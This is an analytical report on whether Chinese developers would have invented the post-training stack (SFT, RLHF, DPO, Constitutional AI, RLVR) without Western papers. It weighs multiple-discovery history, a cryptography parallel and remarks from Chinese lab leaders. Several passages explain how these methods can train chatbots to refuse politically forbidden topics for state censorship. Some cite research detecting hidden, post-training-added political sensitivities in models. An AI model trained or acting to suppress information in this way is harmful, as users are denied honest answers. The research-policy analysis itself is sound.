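# Would Chinese developers have invented the post-training stack independently?

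## What the post-training stack is and what the question asks

A large language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict what comes next in a large body of text. It can continue an essay or a forum thread, but it does not reliably answer questions, turn down requests or work through long problems. Developers add those habits afterwards, using a set of methods called the post-training stack. American and British labs published most of its early parts between 2017 and 2022. Chinese developers use the same parts today, in some cases to keep their chatbots within the state's rules on content. This report asks whether they would have arrived at these methods without the Western papers, and how much longer it would have taken them. The evidence for any answer is indirect, because that history did not happen.

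The answer matters to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as intended, when they decide whether to publish. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit*, argue that the field's methods are dual-use and are already used for censorship. They say that whoever picks the annotators and curates the examples decides what the model learns to prefer, and that where training uses written guidelines, a provider can change the model's positions by editing them. Their main example is China, where rules in force since August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The internet regulator reportedly also has each provider prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

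Ball and Hackemann do not want the research to stop, because badly aligned models also do harm. They do not address whether the censors needed the papers, and much of the argument's force depends on that. If Chinese developers would have had the methods a few months later anyway, publication gave the censors a head start of a few months, which has to be weighed against whatever the papers did for safety everywhere else. The argument is much stronger if the methods would have taken another five years.

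A state can also censor a chatbot without post-training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 646 politically sensitive topics. Sometimes the researchers received the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The message seems to come from a filter outside the model, and such a filter needs no reward models or written principles. Post-training adds the ability to decline or deflect in fluent prose while staying useful on everything else.

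### From base model to assistant

In the audit, the researchers put each topic into one fixed Chinese sentence, which translates as "Please comment on this social issue in China", followed by the topic. One topic was "VPN", the software people use to get round internet blocks. A base model given that line could continue it with almost anything that follows a line like that on the web, such as a student essay, an angry forum post, a paragraph of official prose, or a list of further issues to comment on. Its training data includes text of all these kinds, and nothing in its training so far favours the kind its developer would want.

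The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them, using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining but on a small, chosen set of texts. The model learns to refuse sensitive questions or answer them frankly, depending on which the examples show. SFT has no founding paper in this history because fine-tuning was ordinary practice before the other parts of the stack existed. Its weakness is that it treats all departures from the example much alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the training objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym.

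Comparisons avoid this problem. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and a second network, the reward model, can learn to predict their choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the version that later work builds on, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in June 2017. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from a simulated robot or an Atari game, with no language involved, and picked the one they preferred. The reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained to raise the reward model's scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the basic approach was older. They name close predecessors from 2012 and 2014, and their formula follows a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published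 in 1952. They claimed only to have made the approach work at the scale of modern deep learning.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to a pretrained language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, in September 2019. A year later, in September 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Their loss for the reward model, the quantity that training drives down, is short:

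loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score represents the log odds that a person prefers the chosen answer. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 0, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes them strongly in the other direction.

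One answer to the VPN question explains why people use VPNs and which laws apply to them, and the other is a polite refusal. A labeller told to reward informative answers marks the first as chosen, while a labeller given a list of forbidden topics marks the second. The formula and the code are the same in both cases, so the politics is entirely in the labels.

With a reward model in hand, the developer turns to reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The algorithm in both OpenAI papers was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had published in 2017. The language model does not train on the bare score, though. It trains on

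R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of moving away. Averaged over the model's answers, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose the starting model gave a certain stock refusal a probability of one in a thousand, and training has raised it to one in ten. The log of that hundredfold rise is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the refusal loses 0.46 points of reward.

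Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. A developer who trains a model to censor needs the penalty just as much, because rewarding refusals without it could easily produce a model that gives the same refusal to questions about VPNs and questions about cooking.

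In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which put the steps together for general use. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. SFT used some 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and PPO 31,000. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. SFT and PPO for the largest model together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. So a developer that already had a good base model and knew what to do faced no great hardware barrier at this stage.

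Ouyang and colleagues make two remarks that bear directly on censorship. They say they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and do not claim that this group was the right one. They also say that the same techniques could make a model refuse certain instructions, which they planned to explore. A reader who wanted a model to refuse forbidden topics would therefore have found that use described in the paper.

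*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, Stanford, May 2023) showed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The reward for a response can therefore be written as β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression for r in the loss above gives direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

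Both methods, in their basic form, still need people to compare answers, and a developer who changes the objective needs new comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2022) introduced a method that removes most of this labour from harmlessness training. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. In the first phase, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes a model on the rewrites. In the second phase, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and these judgments replace human ones in training the reward model. The researchers still used human comparisons, but only for helpfulness.

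For the VPN question, a sentence or two in the list of principles now determines whether the assistant is frank or evasive. Bai and colleagues wanted a frank assistant that explains its objections and never just evades. But they also wanted to make it quicker to change a model's objective, and thought developers should adapt the principles to where the model is used. They meant this as a step towards wider consultation, but a censor can adapt the principles in the same way without consulting anyone.

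The evidence suggests, but does not settle, that Chinese models pick up their political caution in post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the tuned model's internal activations on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive questions about China. It did not break down in this way when they applied the same procedure to Llama 2, from the American company Meta. These results are consistent with a sensitivity added in post-training, though the researchers do not claim it was deliberate.

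*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) covers outward behaviour instead. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or invented country. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters, but the experiments cannot show which stage of development produced it.

The newest part of the stack, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has little to do with political caution. A program replaces the reward model and checks whether the final number matches the known answer or the text obeys a stated constraint. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, named the method in November 2024. Its version gave a correct answer 10 points and a wrong one none, and kept the penalty for drifting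 from the starting model. RLVR can't be used on the VPN prompt, since a comment on a social issue has no answer key. It is used for mathematics and other work that a machine can mark, and it is the part of the stack behind long reasoning. The idea is harder to date than the name, because Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of approaches going back to 2022 and credit earlier work with doing the same for mathematics alone.

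By January 2025 one Chinese developer had most of these parts running in a single system. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning that uses GRPO, DeepSeek's own simplification of PPO. Automatic checks supplied the reward for mathematics and code. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with another of its models as the judge. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines". It is unclear from that phrase whether an opinion about VPNs would count as unsafe. DeepSeek cites Ouyang and colleagues for the use of PPO in language models, so it clearly used Western work. How much DeepSeek and its peers would have lacked without that work remains an open question.

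### Three questions that pass for one

This report classifies institutions as Chinese or Western by where they are based, regardless of their researchers' nationality. DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Stanford and the London-based DeepMind are Western. A paper that a Chinese citizen writes at Stanford is therefore a Western paper. The report labels Hong Kong institutions separately and puts them in neither group. This rule suits a question about withholding research because institutions decide what to publish, but it misses the knowledge that researchers take with them when they change jobs.

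"Would they have found it?" can also refer to different achievements. A group invents a method when it develops it without outside evidence that it can be done. It reinvents the method when it has seen a demonstration, such as a public chatbot that follows instructions, and works out for itself how to get the same result. It copies the method when it has the paper or the code. The difference between inventing and reinventing is larger than it may seem, because a demonstration removes the doubt about whether the work will be worthwhile.

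In 2019 that doubt was reasonable. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarising models on 60,000 human judgments and described the results as "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source text. Labellers did not prefer these summaries to an article's first three sentences. A research manager in Beijing or San Francisco could have seen that result and funded something else. The doubt ended after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

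So the answer depends heavily on the counterfactual. In counterfactual A, the paper stays private but the product is public. In B, the developer holds back the paper, the code and, for a time, the product. In C, no Western lab makes the discovery. In each case, the delay is the time Chinese developers would have needed minus the time they needed with the paper. People arguing about censorship and publication often switch from one counterfactual to another, and for RLHF the answers differ widely.

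For A, if OpenAI had never published the InstructGPT paper but had released ChatGPT anyway, a Chinese team would still have had the papers from 2017, 2019 and 2020, which gave the loss and the penalty in full. It would also have had the code released by Ziegler and colleagues and the 64,832 comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues, and it could have queried ChatGPT extensively.

The missing knowledge would have been more mundane. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. They found that the reward model overfits after a single pass if the resulting pairs are all shuffled together, and that keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevents this. They also found that mixing some of the original training text into the PPO stage reverses most of the damage PPO does to other skills. A competent team would run into these problems and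 could probably solve them by experiment in a few months. If it needed ten months without the paper and six with it, the delay would be four months. These figures are invented, but the order of magnitude seems right for a single paper near the end of a published series. If the whole series from 2017 onwards had been withheld, the team would have had much more to guess, even if it could see the product.

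For C there is no product or series to study, so the only guide is OpenAI's own timeline, which ran four years and nine months from the first paper in June 2017 to InstructGPT in March 2022. Another group could have been faster, because OpenAI spent part of that time waiting for better base models, which a later starter would already have had. It could also have been slower. OpenAI's researchers believed in the idea and kept working on it even when their models were only smart copiers, and a group without that conviction might have dropped it or never begun. "Years" is a fair answer to C, and a more precise one would be guesswork. The answer also depends on what C excludes, because the wait would be longer without the older research on learning from preferences than without only the work from 2017 on.

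B falls between A and C, and the delay it would cause has a rough upper limit. If OpenAI had kept InstructGPT and ChatGPT to itself for an extra year, Chinese developers would have spent that year in something like C, then moved to A on the day of release. The delay could hardly exceed the year of secrecy plus the few months of reinvention, and it would be shorter if a Chinese team made progress on its own during that year or if information leaked.

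The cases also differ in who can bring them about. An academic deciding whether to publish an alignment method can bring about only A. Only a company that controls a product and is willing to forgo the income from it can bring about B. Nobody can bring about C, but it is the right case for asking who deserves credit for an idea, and it is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether Chinese developers could have invented the stack independently. But someone can believe that independent invention would have taken them many years and still think that withholding the InstructGPT paper would have delayed them by only a few months.

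## The case that Chinese developers would have found it anyway

Paul Christiano led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences and kept working on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021. Two years later, some people in AI safety were arguing that RLHF had done harm by making language models more useful and so speeding up the field. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* and the discussion under it, Christiano (2023) replied that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team had developed it before it was commercially important, and he thought others would have developed it once it was.

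He also doubted that the field needed RLHF yet, because imitation learning, which amounts to SFT, "works nearly as well" and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious faults. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had given top marks, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference real but modest. He thought ChatGPT took off because anyone could use it and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that training it on good sample dialogues would have had much the same effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

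Christiano was not writing about China, and some of his evidence applies poorly to Chinese developers. He names John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher who turned to language models after GPT-3, as likely to have done RLHF anyway. But Schulman also worked at OpenAI and was the first author of the PPO paper. OpenAI evidently had more than one person who could have built the method, which is little evidence about whether Chinese developers could have. Christiano also recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. His own first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. His history therefore makes RLHF likely at some later date, when base models had become good enough for the method to be worthwhile, rather than inevitable in 2017.

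A commenter in another discussion among alignment researchers went further, arguing that developers could have turned a powerful base model into a chatbot even if RLHF had never existed. Tuning a model on instructions without reinforcement learning was an obvious commercial step, and several groups took it at about the same time as InstructGPT. Google's FLAN, for example, was a language model fine-tuned on ordinary tasks rewritten as instructions.

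Later experiments suggest that it is easy to get a base model to follow instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* describes training two base models, OLMo and Llama 2, on answers without the instructions. The researcher ran the test mainly to confirm that it would fail, but the models followed instructions. If a procedure that crude works, a Chinese team with a good base model and no Western papers would probably have stumbled on some way to make the model answer questions.

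A censor needs more than that, because the model must also refuse nearly every time a forbidden subject comes up, even when users rephrase the question. Christiano's comparison concerns ordinary usefulness, where an occasional bad answer does little harm. SFT may still achieve much of this reliability, since developers could train on the thousands of must-refuse prompts that the Chinese regulator reportedly asks for. It is less clear how well refusals learned by imitation would hold up against determined users.

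A Chinese engineer made a similar claim about DeepSeek in 2025, in a rebuttal to an essay on DeepSeek and American export controls by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The rebuttal circulated widely in Chinese AI circles. In the English version, Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, the engineer calls DeepSeek's results "simply the inevitable next step in the AI race" and argues that any team with enough capital and engineering skill could have achieved them in 2024 or 2025 by following a well-established path. The engineer also writes that DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero, the version of its reasoning model that skips SFT, without any access to OpenAI's data.

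The engineer argues that AI progress builds on open papers, open code and shared engineering practice. The engineer counts RLHF among the existing tools that DeepSeek used well, and grants that the company produced no new mathematics or framework. This is a good argument that Chinese developers copy and improve quickly, and that nobody can withdraw what is already public. It can't show that they would have invented these methods without the papers, because it depends on the papers being available.

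### How the argument works

Anyone who trains a strong base model sees within minutes that it makes a poor assistant, and every developer has a commercial reason to fix that. The tools for fixing it were standard before 2017. Researchers had used policy gradients, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO, since the early 1990s, and the preference formula and fine-tuning were also familiar. On this view, some developer would sooner or later pay people to rate answers, train on the ratings and find that it works.

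The claims about the defect and the tools are hard to dispute. But the tools had been available for years before anyone built InstructGPT, so their existence doesn't prove that Chinese developers would have found the same methods. The case depends mostly on the number of teams looking for a fix.

Suppose that each team has a one in ten chance of finding the method in any given year, independently of the others. With ten teams, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and the median wait is about eight months. With two teams, the chance is 19 percent and the median wait is a little over three years. The numbers are invented, but they show that the same idea, built from the same tools, can take months or years to find, depending on how many teams are trying. Real teams are not independent. If all ten read the same papers and believe that human ratings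 cost too much, they may be no more likely to find the method than two independent teams.

The argument that someone would have found it anyway also depends on which teams count. A researcher deciding whether to withhold a paper can ignore nationality, because a rediscovery published by Google or Stanford undoes the secrecy as thoroughly as one published by Alibaba. For the claim that Chinese developers would have invented the stack themselves, the only teams that count are Chinese ones with a strong base model and a reason to improve it. An argument that sounds convincing for ten teams worldwide may then have to rest on two or three.

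### The evidence from multiple discovery

Sociologists have made the general version of this argument for a century. Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?" listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says people usually conclude from such lists that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators focus on the problem. Merton traces parts of the idea to Francis Bacon and notes that scholars kept rediscovering it without taking it further.

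According to passages quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton had already gone further than the lists in 1961 by proposing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that appear to have a single author. On that view, a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Mark Lemley, a patent scholar at Stanford, extends the argument to famous technologies. He points out that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, and that six people developed the telescope independently in 1608 and 1609. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit separately within a few months of each other, and Noyce had no doubt that someone else would soon have invented it if his company had not. Lemley also reports that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent suits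 are against independent inventors, not copiers, and these data are less open to cherry-picking than anecdotes.

Some of the causes Lemley gives fit RLHF well. When a constraint suddenly lifts, many people can act at once on ideas that were impractical before. His example is a battery that becomes much cheaper and lasts longer, so inventors everywhere start building portable versions of things that used to need a power outlet. A strong base model similarly lifted a constraint, since human ratings had done little to improve GPT-2's summaries but improved GPT-3 a great deal.

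In a rejoinder published by the patent law site IPWatchdog (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson argued that Lemley never properly established that his historical cases were inventions, or that they were simultaneous. Their complaint matters here because the answer depends on how narrowly one describes the invention. Several groups had "some way to make a language model follow instructions" by 2022, but far fewer independently invented the full RLHF recipe. People who think the stack was inevitable tend to have the broad description in mind, and that may well be the right one for a censor who only wants a working product.

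A more serious weakness is that lists of multiples leave out ideas that only one person found and ideas that nobody found. Suppose there are a thousand possible discoveries, and each gets one finder on average, at random. The Poisson formula then gives about 368 that nobody makes, 368 that one person makes and 264 that two or more people make. A historian could easily collect 148 multiples from such a world, although most of the discoveries made there had a single finder.

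Many of the exceptions Lemley discusses began with an accident, as penicillin did, but RLHF did not. The photocopier is a closer comparison. Large companies had every reason to want a better way of copying documents, and their well-funded laboratories were working hard on photographic chemistry. Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, tried electrostatic forces instead, and decades passed before anyone else developed a similar technology. Christiano allows for developers taking a different approach in a similar way when he says that the most likely world without RLHF is one in which hackier alternatives work just as well. Chinese developers might then have had usable assistants for years without RLHF.

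Rivals stop looking for a result once it is in print, so a single recorded finder doesn't mean that no one else would have found it. No one in Beijing had any reason to invent in 2019 what OpenAI had published in 2017, so the lack of an independent Chinese RLHF paper proves very little. But the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any evidence against Merton's hypothesis.

Even if someone else would eventually have made every discovery, the theory doesn't predict how long that would have taken. *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, an English natural philosopher who left much of his work unpublished and whose discoveries others made again. Those discoveries were inevitable in Merton's sense, but the delays varied widely. Cavendish had the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s, about a dozen years before Coulomb published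 it in 1785. He had a form of Ohm's law in 1781, forty-six years before Ohm published his in 1827. Merton thought that a scientist of genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, so losing one person can delay discoveries by many years even if others eventually make them all.

The inventors on the lists mostly shared a literature, which is the biggest problem with applying this evidence to withheld papers. Lemley adopts the economic historian Joel Mokyr's explanation that simultaneous invention results from broad access to a common base of knowledge. When that knowledge is closely guarded, few people are in a position to invent anything, so inventions become rare, and so do simultaneous inventions. If Mokyr is right, simultaneous invention is as frequent as it is in open science partly because of the openness, and it would become less frequent if laboratories stopped publishing.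 Withholding only one late paper, such as InstructGPT's, would reduce it slightly, while withholding the whole series would reduce it much more.

### Public-key cryptography, found twice

A fair test needs a discovery that the first group kept secret, so that the second group can't have learned it from them. Public-key cryptography comes close. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely to thousands of users was slow and expensive. In January 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for opening them, though Ellis had no practical way of doing this.

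Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, devised a working method of public-key encryption in 1973. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard, so the product can be part of the public key while the primes stay private. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

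Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public keys in November 1976, together with a method of key agreement like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found the scheme based on primes in 1977. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had worked out a weaker form of the public-key idea on his own in 1974. The public researchers found key agreement before the prime-number scheme, the reverse of GCHQ's order, as one would expect if they were working independently.

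| Idea | GCHQ | Public researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys in principle | 1970 | 1976 | nearly 7 years |
| Scheme based on primes | 1973 | 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Key agreement | 1974 | 1976 | under 3 years |

This is good evidence that secrecy does not prevent independent discovery for long when the need is growing and the mathematics is available. It is also about the closest historical parallel to a Western lab that hides both its paper and its product. The public cryptographers had no demonstration that the problem could be solved, but they still solved it within seven years. A Chinese team that could use ChatGPT would have started from a much better position, and the commercial pressure after 2022 was far greater than any that Diffie and Hellman faced.

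The comparison makes the inevitability view look stronger than it should. The British and American researchers had the same textbooks and journals, and the mathematics they needed was old and public. GCHQ withheld only its own results, so the case is more like losing a few papers than losing a whole line of research. The story is also known partly because somebody else found the idea again, which left GCHQ with little to protect and some credit to claim. An agency has good reason to keep quiet about a discovery nobody has repeated, so the gaps in the table may come from the cases where secrecy failed soonest.

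## The case that they depended on Western discoveries

Sceptics about Chinese invention in AI say that too few people in China take on problems that, as far as they know, nobody has solved, as Diffie and Hellman did. They accept that Chinese engineers are highly skilled and often improve on what they copy. But they think Chinese labs have mostly followed lines of work that others had already shown to be successful, which is easier than starting one that may fail.

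A rough calculation with invented figures shows why a good lab might behave this way. Suppose a method would be worth $10 million to the lab, and an attempt to develop it costs $3 million. If the managers give it a one in five chance of working, the expected return is $2 million and they turn it down. Then a rival launches a product that depends on the method. The chance now looks more like nine in ten, so the expected return rises to $9 million and the managers approve the work. In this example, the lab starts only because of the rival's discovery. If the rival also publishes a paper, that saves the lab time and money, perhaps cutting the cost to $1 million, but the lab would have gone ahead anyway.

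Fast copying isn't unique to China. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gives an example from biology. After DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built something similar within seven months. The team knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training methods, and its system scored about 80 percent on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. So copying quickly doesn't show that a group lacks ideas of its own. The sceptics need evidence that Chinese labs hold back from new ideas until someone else has tried them.

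### What people inside Chinese AI say

Much of that evidence comes from the developers themselves. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged translation of AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the Beijing developer Zhipu held on 10 January 2026. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, said there that pretraining is very hard, but that Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months or so because others have proved it can be done. Yao said long-term memory and continual learning, in which a model goes on learning from experience, are different because people don't know how to do them or whether they can be done. Yao also said that people in China still prefer safer problems and that too few will take very risky bets. Asked which company would most likely lead the next paradigm, Yao chose OpenAI.

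Yao was still optimistic about the long run. He thought it quite likely that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years, and in another translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he is "very optimistic". He reasoned that China copies new discoveries very quickly and often does better in particular areas, as it had with electric vehicles. The obstacles he named included the machines needed to make advanced chips and a shortage of business customers willing to pay, but he thought the shortage of risk-takers mattered more. He also thought the difference in research culture might be partly a matter of time, since Chinese companies had started about a year after OpenAI. China could lead the AI industry without having founded it, and a government that wants obedient chatbots can use effective methods invented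 elsewhere.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 percent and called that very optimistic. He agreed that Americans take more risks, but he also pointed to a gap in compute. American labs may have ten to a hundred times as much, he said, and they put a great deal of it into next-generation research, while Qwen uses most of its compute to deliver to users. A lab with so little to spare needs better odds before it tries an experiment. Lin also recalled declining to make a bet in 2021, when Alibaba's chip team asked him whether large models would still be transformers, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, in three years' time, which is how long a new chip takes to produce. They were, and he regrets not having pushed the chip team harder.

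Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned the audience not to read too much into the success of Chinese open models. He said most American models are closed and the gap "might still be widening", though in the Geopolitechs version he says only that it may not have narrowed. Tang also recalled that a year or two earlier, when companies had ten thousand GPUs, Chinese professors had one or none. Universities are a natural place for research that may fail, so this shortage could explain some of the caution that Yao attributes to culture.

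The three men were discussing 2026 and what comes after current methods, and nobody asked them whether Chinese labs could have produced RLHF. They also had some reason to dwell on what they lacked, and the moderator ended the panel with an appeal for more capital and compute. But they know these labs from the inside, and their remarks were unflattering ones to make in front of their own industry.

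Nathan Lambert, the first author of the *Tülu 3* paper, formed a similar impression when he visited many of the leading Chinese labs in 2026. He called the companies "perfect fast-followers" in his newsletter, Interconnects, that May. Building a strong model takes a lot of unglamorous work on data and training details, and he found researchers willing to do it without fighting to get their own ideas into the final model. Many core contributors are students, who drop old assumptions easily. Lambert treated the idea that Chinese researchers start fewer new fields as a stereotype, but one that people in the labs took seriously. Leaders at the more academic labs told him they wanted a more ambitious research culture, but some technical leaders doubted that it would come soon because education and incentives would have to change first.

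A reader who works at one of the labs replied that Lambert had missed the rivalry between them, probably because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor. The reader agreed that the engineering culture is strong and helps the labs execute quickly, but doubted that it would be enough to build superintelligence. The reader wrote that this also takes thinking across science, politics and morality, which a pure engineering mindset, along with power, often crowds out. The reader objected to Lambert's admiration but didn't dispute his description of the labs as fast followers. The accounts overlap, since Lambert's hosts included Zhipu and Qwen, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

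### Compute, and the labs that left RLHF alone

Ho's argument is about resources rather than culture. He thinks major discoveries tend to come from the labs with the most compute because they can run the most experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The richest labs can also outbid others for talent. By Ho's figures, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws (the formulas that predict how models improve with size) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

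Compute also affects whether a good idea appears to work when tested. Epoch AI's survey of algorithmic advances distinguishes those that help at every scale from those that do little, or even harm, until a developer uses a lot of compute. Preference training may be the second kind, since it did poorly on GPT-2. Christiano expected some of the methods meant to build on RLHF to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. A lab with only small models could therefore have had the right idea, tested it properly and dropped it because the results were poor.

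Ho admits in a note that these innovations may not have needed much compute, though he considers it significant that compute-rich labs made them. But those labs also paid the highest salaries and believed most strongly in large models, and the historical record isn't enough to separate these causes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically, although the compute needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year. The argument that innovation depends on abundant compute is even weaker for post-training, because tuning InstructGPT took far less compute than training its base model. The gap Ho describes is also recent. The United States did not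 restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022, so large Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia chips while OpenAI was developing RLHF.

Oliver Habryka's reply to Christiano bears more directly on RLHF. Habryka argued that if the method had been inevitable, other labs should have been building it. Yet between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no capabilities lab without ties to OpenAI set up an RLHF pipeline. Habryka left out Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind is a harder case because it was training chatbots on human preferences by 2022, but it had hired Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Habryka put the interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

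That silence is stronger evidence if many labs could have built the pipeline. Suppose five outside labs had a suitable language model for the full two and a half years, or 12.5 lab-years in total. If each had a 30 percent chance per year of building the pipeline, the chance that none would do so is 0.7^12.5, or about 1 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance per year, it is 27 percent. Habryka's observation is therefore strong evidence that labs were not rushing to develop RLHF, but only weak evidence that they would have taken decades to do so.

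These Chinese labs could all read the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, so they had no need to invent RLHF, but they did not think it worth the trouble until they saw ChatGPT, a product. If that is right, withholding the papers would have made little difference to them compared with withholding the product. Western labs with plenty of money and compute passed over the same papers, so the Chinese labs' decision to do so is weak evidence about Chinese labs in particular.

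Habryka also rejected Christiano's claim that RLHF had not yet mattered commercially. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this than example dialogues could. A censor would want the same kind of control. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, became notorious for hostile replies to users. Habryka later pointed to it as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

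### A sceptic's forecast, scored

In *The State of Chinese AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2024) set out an "extreme bear case" in November 2024. Gwern attached dates to the claims, which makes them easier to check than most opinions about Chinese research culture. Gwern argued that China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, but in small lots, while a frontier model needs a great many in one place under one owner. Chinese developers were tuning existing models and cloning Western products because that was safe. Lifting the chip sanctions would not change much, since the deeper problems were weak demand, political risk and investors who could hold a founder personally liable for a failed company. China would catch up with any given achievement, but the frontier would have moved on by then, so China would always be "just 6 months behind".

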